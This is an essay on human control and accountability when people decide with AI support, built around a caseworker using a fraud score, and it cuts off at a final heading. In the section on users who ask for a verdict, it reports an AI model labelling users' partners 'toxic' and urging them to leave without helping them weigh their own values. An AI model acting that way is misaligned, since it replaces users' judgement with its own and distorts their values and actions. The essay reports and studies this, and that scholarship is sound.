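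Tracking means that the arrangement responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. One could test the fraud score similarly by asking whether the man in the hostel would have kept his payments if he had stayed at his old address, with everything else about his claim the same. If so, the office is responding to addresses instead of fraud.

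The reasons can belong to designers, legislators or policymakers rather than the caseworker, so a benefits system could in principle be under meaningful human control even if nothing the caseworker thinks affects it. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful control of it in this sense and is culpable for the attack. The theory therefore addresses whether people control the system at all, not the narrower question of whether this caseworker decides.

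Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system meet two conditions. She must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may fairly blame her for those effects. It is not enough for different people to meet one condition each. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A benefits office would have the same problem if the supplier's analysts knew how often the score was wrong but thought checking it was the caseworkers' job, while the caseworkers accepted that job but believed the score was nearly always right.

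Tracing also provides the rule that the equation lacked. Philosophers commonly hold that a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even though he was incapable at the time, because his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to several people and their machines. Aeroplanes, for example, have systems that steer them away from collisions. A pilot should check beforehand, or have someone check for him, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for an accident that he can no longer prevent. If he was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to the people who designed or maintained the system. Designers must not make the check unduly difficult.

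This gives the caseworker something to do about conditions she doesn't control. She can ask what the score measures and whether overrides go through, and report that ten minutes is too short. If her manager then changes nothing, he is largely responsible for the resulting mistakes. However, a junior official can't refuse a caseload as easily as a pilot can refuse to fly.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that the relevant reasons often fail to show that one option is best, or even that the options are equally good. In his example, an officer who must respond to mutinous soldiers can defensibly negotiate or punish. Inventing precise weights for justice and deterrence would not reveal a correct answer. Likewise, an official might defensibly suspend the payments of a claimant who reported a new job late, or send him a warning. Tracking can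 rule out some responses but gives no basis for choosing between these two. Kozlovski adds that the official would not learn from a list of the reasons for suspension why the system had not recommended the warning, and that she may hesitate to contest a reasonable recommendation. If he is right, a person's power to choose matters even when the tool has made no mistake.

### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

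*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. One is that the system should have an explicit domain of use, which covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. The paper's example is a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. Another is that people and software should work from compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. Otherwise, a driver may believe the car is steering itself when the software has returned control to the driver.

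Their third property, which bears most directly on the caseworker, is that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority to control the system, and her authority should not exceed her ability. Ability includes time and tools as well as skill, so a car that alerts its driver at the last second reduces his ability to steer it to safety. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also describe a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. He has authority but lacks the ability he would gain by assessing the candidates himself. If an office makes a caseworker responsible for forty decisions when she has time to examine five, her responsibility exceeds her ability. The office can correct this by giving her more time or making her responsible for fewer decisions.

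The fourth property links the system's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system's design or use should know at the time that she is responsible for it. Others should later be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions behind it, so someone must record those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. In the benefits office, the records would have to cover who chose the score's threshold and who set the ten minutes, as well as who clicked "approve".

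### Measuring the human share of a decision

A measure of how much a person contributes would make it easier to compare responsibility with authority and ability. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes one for causal responsibility, which is a person's actual contribution to outcomes, as distinct from her duties, legal liability or moral responsibility.

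They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an event has two possible outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a system that gives a classification or recommendation and leaves the choice to a person, her share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

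where Z is the final action and Y is what the system supplies. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. The share is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the action, and 1 if the two are independent.

For example, suppose the tool recommends "suspend" for half of all claims and "continue" for the other half, and the caseworker departs from 10 per cent of each kind. Half of the payments are still suspended, so H(Z) is 1 bit. She follows each recommendation with probability 0.9, so H(Z|Y) is about 0.47 bits. Her share is therefore about 0.47, which is not the same as the proportion of decisions she changes (0.1). If she departs from 1 per cent of each kind, her share is about 0.08, and if she never departs it is 0.

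The measure detects some pseudo-options because Z is the final action, not her click. If the software ignores every override, her share is 0 no matter how often she objects. But the measure has two serious weaknesses as a test of whether she decides.

A careful reviewer who always agrees with the tool scores 0 on this measure, the same as a colleague who approves every claim without opening the file. The reviewer would have overridden a bad recommendation, but the measure reflects only what she did. Over a long run with an imperfect tool, she would probably find errors and her score would rise, but over a few weeks with a good tool it might not.

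But random departures score high. A caseworker who rolls a ten-sided die for each claim and departs from the recommendation whenever she rolls a one also scores 0.47. If she decides every claim by tossing a coin, she scores 1. Neither procedure responds to anybody's reasons, so both make tracking worse. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking depends mainly on how well a system's behaviour aligns with people's reasons, not on the causal relation between them.

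The general form of the measure replaces Y with everything the system measured, inferred and selected, which has another odd consequence. Suppose the caseworker overrides the tool exactly when a claimant has just left hospital, and the tool's data include hospital stays. Anyone with those data could predict what she will do, so her share is 0, even though only she gave the stays any weight.

These results matter less if one treats the number only as Douer and Meyer define it, as a person's average unique contribution. But they also propose it as an estimate of how meaningful human involvement is. An office that rewarded high shares on that basis would encourage its staff to override the system at random.

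### What the measure predicts and what people did

Douer and Meyer also calculate what share an ideally rational person would take, given her own ability and the system's. This person has some information of her own, knows how accurate the system is and combines the two in the best way. In their example of a weapon that classifies targets, her share falls below 20 per cent when the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. Her share rises if she and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. A caseworker who thinks wrongful suspensions are far worse than the designers did should therefore depart from the tool's advice more often, even when the tool is accurate.

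The model does not include time, so it cannot represent the ten-minute limit. For the same reason, it can assign the same share to a person who must approve each action and to one who must object in time to stop it.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes an early test in which 60 students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw a rectangle whose height was a clue to whether an item was defective, and a red or green signal from a classification system, and then accepted or rejected the item. The researchers made the heights easy to tell apart for half of the students and hard for the rest. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 87 per cent of items correctly and one that classified 69 per cent correctly. Afterwards the students rated their own contribution on a scale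 from 1 to 7.

A second experiment gave 30 other students the harder task and two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from sound ones. One was tuned to the students' incentives. The other rarely missed a defect but raised so many alarms that only about half were correct.

| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
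| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate, same incentives | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate, many alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the average measured shares correlated at 0.98 with the predictions and at 0.94 with the students' ratings. These correlations are based on only six averages, and they don't show that some shares were far too large. Students with the hard task and an accurate system that shared their incentives took more than three times the ideal share, because they overestimated their own ability. This made their decisions worse, and in the first experiment they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the signal.

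The students' ratings also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. They had unusually good evidence about both, because the screen showed them after every choice whether they had been right. A caseworker rarely learns whether a suspension was justified, so her impression of the tool may be a less reliable guide to how much she contributed to the decision.

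## Whose values a recommended decision expresses

A caseworker who overrides one recommendation in ten contributes measurably to her office's decisions, but that measure does not show whether the decisions reflect what she cares about. In the other nine cases, she may be applying a view of fraud and hardship that she would reject if she saw it written down. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It concerns whose decision it was rather than who is to blame, and it can arise even when nobody has made a mistake.

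### Susan's shortlist

Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter at a large company who can offer a job to only one of many applicants. If she read every application herself, she would judge them by what she values in a candidate on the company's behalf. She wants a diverse staff with a balance of men and women, but she sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics. In Zeiser's view, the decision is hers because it expresses her character as a recruiter through these judgements.

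Susan is short of time, so she uses a tool that ranks the applicants and recommends some of them. She understands roughly how it works, but not exactly how it weighs experience against education or how a declared commitment to diversity affects the ranking. Any tool that recommends an action presupposes an aim, a suitable way to reach it and some way of weighing drawbacks and side effects. An attributability gap arises if these assumptions significantly influence whom Susan hires and she has not endorsed them. The decision is then less hers than if she had understood and accepted them.

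Suppose the tool has its facts right about two finalists and ranks one first because he used to work 70 hours a week. Susan follows the ranking, and the company gets a capable employee, but her choice expresses a preference for employees who work long hours, which she does not have.

Zeiser thinks that Susan needs insight into the tool's criteria even if they match her own. He draws on Robin Zheng's work on implicit bias, which distinguishes a person who would endorse her bias if she knew about it from one who would not. But this distinction does not support his claim, because Susan would endorse matching criteria if she saw them. A better defence is that Susan's values do not explain whom she hires, since the ranking and her choice would stay the same if she came to value different qualities.

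Even a recruiter who always takes the first name on the list expresses some values, because she shows how much she cares about speed and how willing she is to risk other people's prospects on a ranking she does not understand. Zeiser says that how sure a person wants to be of her facts reveals a good deal about her. A colleague could therefore fairly criticise Susan for trusting the tool so readily, but would be wrong to conclude that she likes workaholics.

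### Three remedies

Zeiser's first remedy is to let users examine and endorse the tool's value judgements. When she starts using the tool, Susan would need a general account of what it favours, and then a more specific one for each recommendation. Explanations of AI output can help, but they mostly show which details of an application affected the result, and she must still work out why those details should count. Sometimes there is hardly any rationale to find. For example, the software that predicts other physicians' choices of breast cancer treatment does not show whether those physicians were trying to prolong life or spare patients side effects.

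The second remedy is to let users adjust the criteria, since examining them is little help to Susan if she disagrees with them. Michal Gal distinguishes algorithmic assistants that carry out preferences the user has stated, those that let her choose from a menu, and those that use her data to predict what she wants. Zeiser prefers the first two kinds, because a user may not know what a predictive assistant has assumed about her.

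Customisation raises the question of whose values should count. Rosalind McDougall wants medical AI to adapt to the patient's values, which may differ from the doctor's. In a benefits office, two caseworkers who chose different settings could treat identical claims differently, even though legislators have already settled many of these questions. It would be reasonable to let caseworkers adjust only what the law leaves to their discretion. A caseworker can make the other rules her own by understanding them and accepting them as part of her job, much as Susan judges on behalf of her company.

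The third remedy is to use tools that only describe, and to leave every value judgement to the user. Zeiser thinks this avoids the most obvious problems. But developers still have to decide what a model should predict, which cases it should learn from and what standard of fairness it should meet. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women, largely because of unrepresentative training data. A developer who wanted to correct this would have to decide what counts as a representative set of faces, and Zeiser agrees with the philosopher Justin Biddle that no value-neutral answer exists.

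Philosophers of science have long argued that even accepting a factual claim involves values, because someone must judge how much evidence is enough. In the case of a fraud flag, one can calculate the value judgement. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, L the loss from paying a fraudulent claim and H the harm from suspending a sound one. Suspending the payment does less expected harm than continuing it when

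pL > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (H + L)

If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed fraud, officials should suspend a claim only when the probability of fraud is above 0.8. If it is a quarter as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2. So if a supplier sets its tool to flag every claim above 0.2 and the office suspends every flagged claim, the office is acting as though missed fraud were four times as bad as wrongful suspension, though the caseworker may believe the reverse. Showing her the probability instead of the flag would let her make this choice herself, but she still would not know whether the developers had counted honest mistakes on a form as fraud.

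### Values in other people's advice

Susan could have asked a colleague to draw up the shortlist, and the colleague's preferences would have influenced it too. Doctors likewise rely on studies whose authors decided how much evidence was enough. Zeiser concedes that people cannot avoid outsourcing some value judgements, but replies that machine learning involves them at many stages and that developers often make them by intuition. He cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who compares parts of this work to a "dark art" that textbooks seldom cover.

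This reply is not very strong. An experienced recruiter may also be unable to say how she weighs a gap in a CV, and a supplier could document its choices more fully than she could document hers. A more important difference is that Susan can ask her colleague why someone is missing from the list, and the colleague may change her mind. Most ranking tools don't allow this kind of exchange, though a chatbot can at least offer further arguments.

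Another difference is scale. Applicants whom one recruiter dislikes can apply elsewhere, but a tool that many employers use may turn them away everywhere. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises a similar concern about chatbots. People send ChatGPT about a billion messages a day, so any moral leaning in its answers could affect a whole society's morality. Scale is a good reason to worry about widely used tools, but it doesn't make Susan's decision any less hers than if she had followed her colleague's list without understanding it. Zeiser's argument seems to apply to any opaque advice, including advice from people.

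It may also seem to ask too much, since no caseworker could examine every assumption behind a fraud score. Zeiser accepts that users can know only so much, and suggests that attributability comes in degrees. A decision is more or less a person's own depending on how well she understands the tool and how closely the value judgements built into it match hers. Whether a gap is a problem depends on how much individual judgement matters for the task.

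His definition also covers only values that significantly influence the outcome, which makes the demand easier to meet. If the tool estimates the probability of fraud at 0.95, it would recommend suspension under either threshold above, and the caseworker can own the decision without choosing between them. At 0.4 the recommendation depends on the threshold, so she needs to know what it is.

### Where the human decision point lies

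Crompton (2021) notes in *The decision-point-dilemma* that AI decision support can greatly influence users' decisions. According to Zeiser, Crompton argues that this can make it hard to identify a purely human decision point. Crompton also questions whether it is appropriate to blame users whose psychological biases incline them to rely on AI too much.

RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prison inmates in Catalonia will reoffend, illustrates how hard it can be to tell whose values a decision expresses. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes how its users see the system's assessment before they confirm or modify it. They agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time. Frequent agreement doesn't prove carelessness, but the procedure doesn't record what users would have concluded alone, and they may not know themselves.

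Important choices may also come before the person makes a decision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* distinguishes AI that supports a decision from AI with "effective decision influence", which can affect the options a surgeon considers, how she ranks them or whether she regards a patient as eligible for an operation. If a tool ranks 250 applicants and Susan reads only the first ten applications, she makes a real choice among those ten, but nobody has made a decision about the other 240.

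In larger organisations, one person may form a judgement and another approve it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that qualifications can get lost in between. For example, an analyst might write that a forecast holds only if interest rates stay low. If an AI summary omits that condition, the executive approves a firmer claim than the analyst made. The paper proposes that closing this gap between the original judgement and the approved one, while keeping the executive's power to intervene, would reduce the risks to accountability more than adding another formal approval would. This proposition is theoretical and still needs testing. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) calls for "judgment ownership checkpoints" and for records of what the AI did, because an AI that edits a text affects the work differently from one that recommends a decision.

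Requiring a purely human decision point is too strict, since a caseworker who consults a colleague would not have one either. It is enough that her own values could still change the result at some point. An office could create such a point by asking her to note a provisional view of each claim before it shows her the recommendation. She could then also see how often the tool changes her mind.

### How far advice moves moral judgement

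A person could listen to a recommendation and still keep her own view of what matters. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested whether US military cadets did so. They randomly assigned 41 cadets to work with a humanoid robot and 21 to work with a human adviser for three months, in a course that included command-and-control exercises. Robot and human advisers did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

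Each cadet then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Saving every civilian would result in about 6 million deaths in total, and saving every soldier about 4 million. The cadets answered first without advice, again after their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and a third time after it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

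After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the opposite recommendation. The rates were similar whether the recommendations came from the robot (20 of 41, then 18 of 20) or the human (10 of 21, then all 10). Of the 30 who changed at first, 16 ended with their original answer and 14 with a different one.

Cadets said they were just following the adviser in at most 8 per cent of their explanations. They wrote instead about the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the duty of soldiers to accept risk. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The advice may have reminded cadets of considerations they already cared about, in which case their answers may still have been attributable to them. Or many of them may have adopted whichever consideration they had heard last. The second round of changes does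 not settle this, because the second recommendation was close to what most cadets had preferred at the start. Those who followed it may have been returning to their own view.

The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers just because they were asked again. That is unlikely to explain every change, since all 34 cadets who changed their answer in the last round moved towards protecting civilians, as the adviser had just recommended. But they may have wanted to please the researchers, and every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order. The groups were also so small that the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the robot and human advisers.

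An earlier experiment avoids some of these problems by randomly giving people opposite advice. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers for and against. They showed each of 1,851 US residents one of these answers. The participants then judged whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person, or to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. The analysis covered the 767 people who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. Those who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often in both dilemmas, and in the bridge case the advice reversed the majority view. Telling people that the adviser was a chatbot made almost no difference.

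Krügel and colleagues also asked people whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80 per cent said yes. That figure alone doesn't show that anyone was wrong, because advice that changes some people's minds leaves many others' unchanged. The better evidence is that the judgements people said they would have made on their own differed according to the advice. If people had discounted the advice correctly, these judgements would have been the same on average whichever argument they had read. Some people had therefore adopted a randomly chosen moral view and believed that they had held it all along.

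*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies, with 1,925 participants in total, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did. ChatGPT's advice had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, and no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

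Advice about facts can also lead people away from what they want to do. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-warfare experiments, with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. In each trial, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then had to recall the symbol on one of the images and, after hearing a robot's opinion, decide whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them at random in half of the trials.

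When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. In these trials their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. The researchers did not intend the task to resemble real targeting, and participants never learned whether they had been right. Even so, they were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests that they wanted stronger evidence before killing. They were still applying their own values to the robot's advice, but because they often accepted false information, civilians received less protection than the participants probably wanted.

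### Users who ask for a verdict

The people in these experiments received advice whether or not they wanted it, whereas chatbot users often ask for it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One pattern they looked for was "value judgment distortion potential", in which a user hands over moral judgements to the assistant, so that its values might replace her own. They classed a conversation as severe if the user did this systematically, for example by telling Claude that she trusted only its ethical guidance.

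Severe cases occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Milder problems were more common on personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. On value judgements, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely argued with the answer. Claude labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without helping them work out what they wanted from a relationship.

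Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful only if it leaves a person with false beliefs, value judgements that are not her own or actions that conflict with her values. People reasonably defer to doctors, for example. The study found users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me". It found no one in the main sample whose value judgements had demonstrably changed against her own values. But the method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and the people in Krügel and colleagues' experiment often failed to recognise that they had been influenced.

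User ratings are also a poor guide. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users rated those with at least moderate potential for distortion more favorably than average, and those in which they had already acted against their values less favorably. The classifiers were imperfect, and private conversations differ from official decisions. Still, if officials respond as these users did, an office that selects its advisory system by staff satisfaction might well choose one that gives confident verdicts.

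### Values that change with use

Zeiser asks whether a decision fits the values a person holds when she makes it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, also ask how she came to hold them. They think a person's autonomy within a field of work, such as medicine or finance, depends on skilled competence and authentic value-formation. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements in the field. Authentic value-formation is the ability to develop values and preferences for that work that are genuinely one's own.

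Competence includes knowing when to stop relying on a tool and check it. A radiologist who sees that a patient has not held his breath during an MRI scan will pause it, because the images would be inaccurate. AI output rarely comes with such a sign. Competence can also decline through lack of practice. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study of auditors with similar experience, in which those who had worked mainly with audit-support software were less able to perform audit tasks. A caseworker who cannot recognise a bad recommendation will sometimes produce results that conflict with her values, even if she knows exactly what they are.

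Zeiser's first remedy faces a problem if the tool can change its user's values. After a year with a tool that favours long hours, Susan might come to admire workaholics. If she then examined its criteria, she would sincerely endorse them, and the attributability gap would close because the tool had changed her values. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change of values is authentic only if the person can become aware of it. Otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her deeper commitments.

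Two experiments suggest that people may not notice when an AI system changes their values. Vicente and Matute found that people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant that was biased for or against social media, and their own opinions afterwards leaned the same way. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30 per cent when it did not. The first experiment measured classification errors rather than values, and it tested people on only one later task. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that people's values drift over years of using such systems.

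One of Buijsman and colleagues' proposals for protecting competence is to give users specific reasons for doubt, such as a warning when a case differs greatly from the system's training data. NarxCare, which predicts whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted, can count painkillers that a patient bought for a pet. If a note identified veterinary prescriptions, the doctor would know to discount the score. But doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences, so a doctor might see that the score is wrong and still not dare to act on her own judgement.

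Another proposal is to give people and AI separate tasks. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and a patient went for further tests if either found signs of cancer. This arrangement detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists. It also gives the radiologist a clear decision of her own, because she reaches her conclusion without seeing the machine's, although she cannot stop a referral that the machine triggers. Where people and AI must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people regularly practice without the AI, much as pilots train to maintain their skills.

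To protect authentic values, they suggest "positive friction", small obstacles that make users stop and reflect on what they want. They admit that its effectiveness needs more research. They also want systems to adapt to users, so that users have less reason to adapt to the systems, because nobody could consciously consider every small shift in their own values. Such adaptation would help a doctor whose culture the developers had overlooked. But it would be dangerous with the racist admissions officer whom Sterz and colleagues describe. He now has to override the system to reject some of the applicants it recommends, and a system that learned his preferences would stop recommending them.

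## Giving reasons for a decision, and when to defer to the machine

A caseworker may agree with every value built into a fraud score and still be unable to tell a claimant much about why his payments stopped, because she knows only that the score was high. Philosophers disagree about whether she needs to know what made it high, or whether good grounds for trusting the tool are enough.

### An argument for explanations

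The philosophers Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith argued in 2022 that people who decide with the help of AI often need an explanation of its advice. They are mainly concerned with accountability, in the sense of fair blame. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When an AI-supported decision seriously wrongs someone, there should be a person whom others can fairly blame for it.
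2. If the system decides by itself, there is often no such person, because its developers and buyers could not foresee the wrong or did their best to prevent it.
3. Such decisions therefore often need a person who makes them herself and is directly responsible for them.
4. A person is directly responsible for a wrong only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the description that makes it wrong.
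5. A person who receives advice from an opaque system is often not in that position unless she has an explanation of the advice.
6. She therefore often needs an explanation, and the most suitable kind states the reasons on which the system relied.

In their example, a manager named Herbert rejects April, a Black applicant, because his company's hiring tool recommended it. The tool is biased against Black women, but a trustworthy organisation has accredited it and Herbert reasonably believes it is fair. He knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for the discrimination. If the tool had listed April's university, hobbies and postcode as the basis for its recommendation, he might have noticed that the university was historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and begun to doubt the advice.

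Baum and colleagues support the first premise by appealing to incentives and justice. They argue that people who expect blame take more care, and that April should be able to demand an apology from someone. They accept exceptions, such as self-driving cars that are much safer than human drivers but leave no time to explain anything to a person. In such cases, having fewer deaths may be better, even if there is sometimes nobody to blame.

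The second premise is weaker than it looks. If tests show that one in twenty of a tool's suspensions is unjustified, a manager can foresee that some claimants will be wronged, even though he usually cannot foresee which ones. Others can blame him if he imposes this risk without good reason. Baum and colleagues reply that the tool might be the best one possible, in which case he has done nothing wrong. But then a caseworker who carefully follows the same tool may have done nothing wrong either, so adding her to the procedure does not guarantee that someone is to blame.

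The fourth premise applies the knowledge condition that most philosophers accept. However, knowing about a risk can also make a person blameworthy. If Herbert knows that hiring tools often have hidden biases and doesn't try to check this one, April can at least blame him for taking that risk with her application.

### When Herbert disagrees with the tool

Baum and colleagues defend the fifth premise with a second version of the case. Herbert has read the ten best applications himself and put April among the top three. She has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. The tool leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have found that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary. Even if he wanted to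 harm the company by hiring badly, he would not know which choice to make.

It is too strong to call Herbert's choice arbitrary. If he knew how often the tool had been right when it disagreed with recruiters, he would have a good reason to side with it or against it. Similarly, a patient who cannot follow two doctors' arguments can choose the doctor with the better record. But Herbert would still not know from the tool's record whether he was discriminating against April. Evidence of reliability can therefore justify his choice without giving him the knowledge that blame requires, and the fifth premise holds in this narrower form.

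As for the sixth premise, stated reasons would help Herbert find out where he and the tool differ. They may differ on the facts, such as how much experience April has, or on how the facts bear on the decision. Suppose both have the information that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. Neither gives her credit for the degree. The tool also counts the bribe against her, while Herbert, who is not very scrupulous, thinks a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company. Learning that the tool would have recommended April if there had been no bribe would not help him much, because that does not show which role the bribe played.

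Such reasons are hard to get from a neural network, which may contain nothing that corresponds to them. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives similar recommendations in similar cases and taking the reasons from that. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) doubt that this would be enough, because they think these methods reveal correlations, which a doctor has to interpret as reasons using her own assumptions. An explanation that left out the bias could be worse than none, because Herbert would wrongly think he knew what he was doing.

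### Evaluating reasons before acting

By the time people ask whom to blame for a harm, it is too late to prevent it. Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, points out that a person can sincerely promise to accept the blame if things go wrong and still do nothing to prevent that. She therefore separates responsibility *for* a decision, which concerns its results, from responsibility *in* making it, which includes a commitment to preventing harm.

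In a version of her example, a father is deciding whether to adopt an animal he cannot see. He wants a dog and must not bring home a wolf. His only evidence is an image classifier's percentage score for "dog". The classifier has a high success rate, but like the wolf-and-husky software that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, it learned to recognise wolves by the snow in its training pictures. It could therefore classify a wolf photographed on grass as a dog.

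Babushkina thinks the father should ask what he needs to know about the classifier before its output is a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog. If he cannot find out, he should look for other evidence or admit that he is taking a risk with his family. She regards this as both a moral obligation and a requirement of rationality. If he thought only about blame, he might instead ask whether anyone could hold him responsible for a bitten child when he had merely followed a recommendation.

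Giving only a success rate cannot meet this obligation, because the father needs to know whether the developers measured it on pictures like his. A caseworker could ask whether the fraud score is as accurate for people who have just moved as for others.

Babushkina goes further and concludes that nobody should use AI in decisions without some additional way of checking the truth. She thinks that when a belief based on a classifier's output is correct, this is largely luck. Her conclusion is hard to accept as a general rule. She contrasts AI with syllogisms, which guarantee a true conclusion from true premises, but people reasonably rely on doctors and witnesses, who offer no such guarantee. A classifier that had been right about thousands of varied photographs would give the father a good reason for his belief.

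Individual users do not have to do all the checking themselves. A benefits office could test the score on its own claimants every year and tell its staff where the score fails. Caseworkers would then only have to check whether a claim is of a kind that the score handles badly.

### The case for deferring

*Epistemic Deference to AI* by Lange (2025) sets out an argument that caseworkers should replace their own reasons with the tool's verdict if tests show that it is more accurate than they are. If an authority reliably outperforms a person, she will be right most often by adopting its conclusions, and any compromise with her own opinion risks making her less accurate. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski developed this argument for human authorities. On this view, a caseworker who overrides a good tool on a hunch acts irresponsibly, because her extra mistakes harm claimants and taxpayers.

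Overriding a machine can do harm. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, cite a rollercoaster accident that seriously injured five people at the British theme park Alton Towers after someone overruled a computerised safety system.

Suppose the tool is right on 90 of every 100 claims, a caseworker working alone is right on 80, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 72 claims and wrong on two. They will disagree on the other 26, and the tool will be right on 18 of those.

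If she always follows the tool, she gets 90 claims right. If she overrides it in ten of the disagreements, picked at random, she gets about 86 right. But if she chooses the ten well, so that seven of her overrides are correct, she gets 94 right. The tool's greater overall accuracy therefore does not settle whether she should override it in a particular case. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should override it when she is more likely than not to be right about that case. If one kind is worse, the threshold shifts, as it does for the fraud flag.

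A caseworker may have information the tool lacks, such as a letter from the claimant explaining a suspicious bank transfer. But people overestimate themselves, as Douer and Meyer's students did. An office could test its caseworkers' hunches by recording their overrides and checking later which were correct.

Lange thinks a user should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the area in which it has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. He describes this as treating the output as one reason among others. In practice it is closer to full deference with exceptions, since her own assessment changes nothing unless one of the four conditions holds. The exceptions still matter a great deal to the caseworker, because the last one covers the claimant's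 letter, though not a vague feeling about him.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

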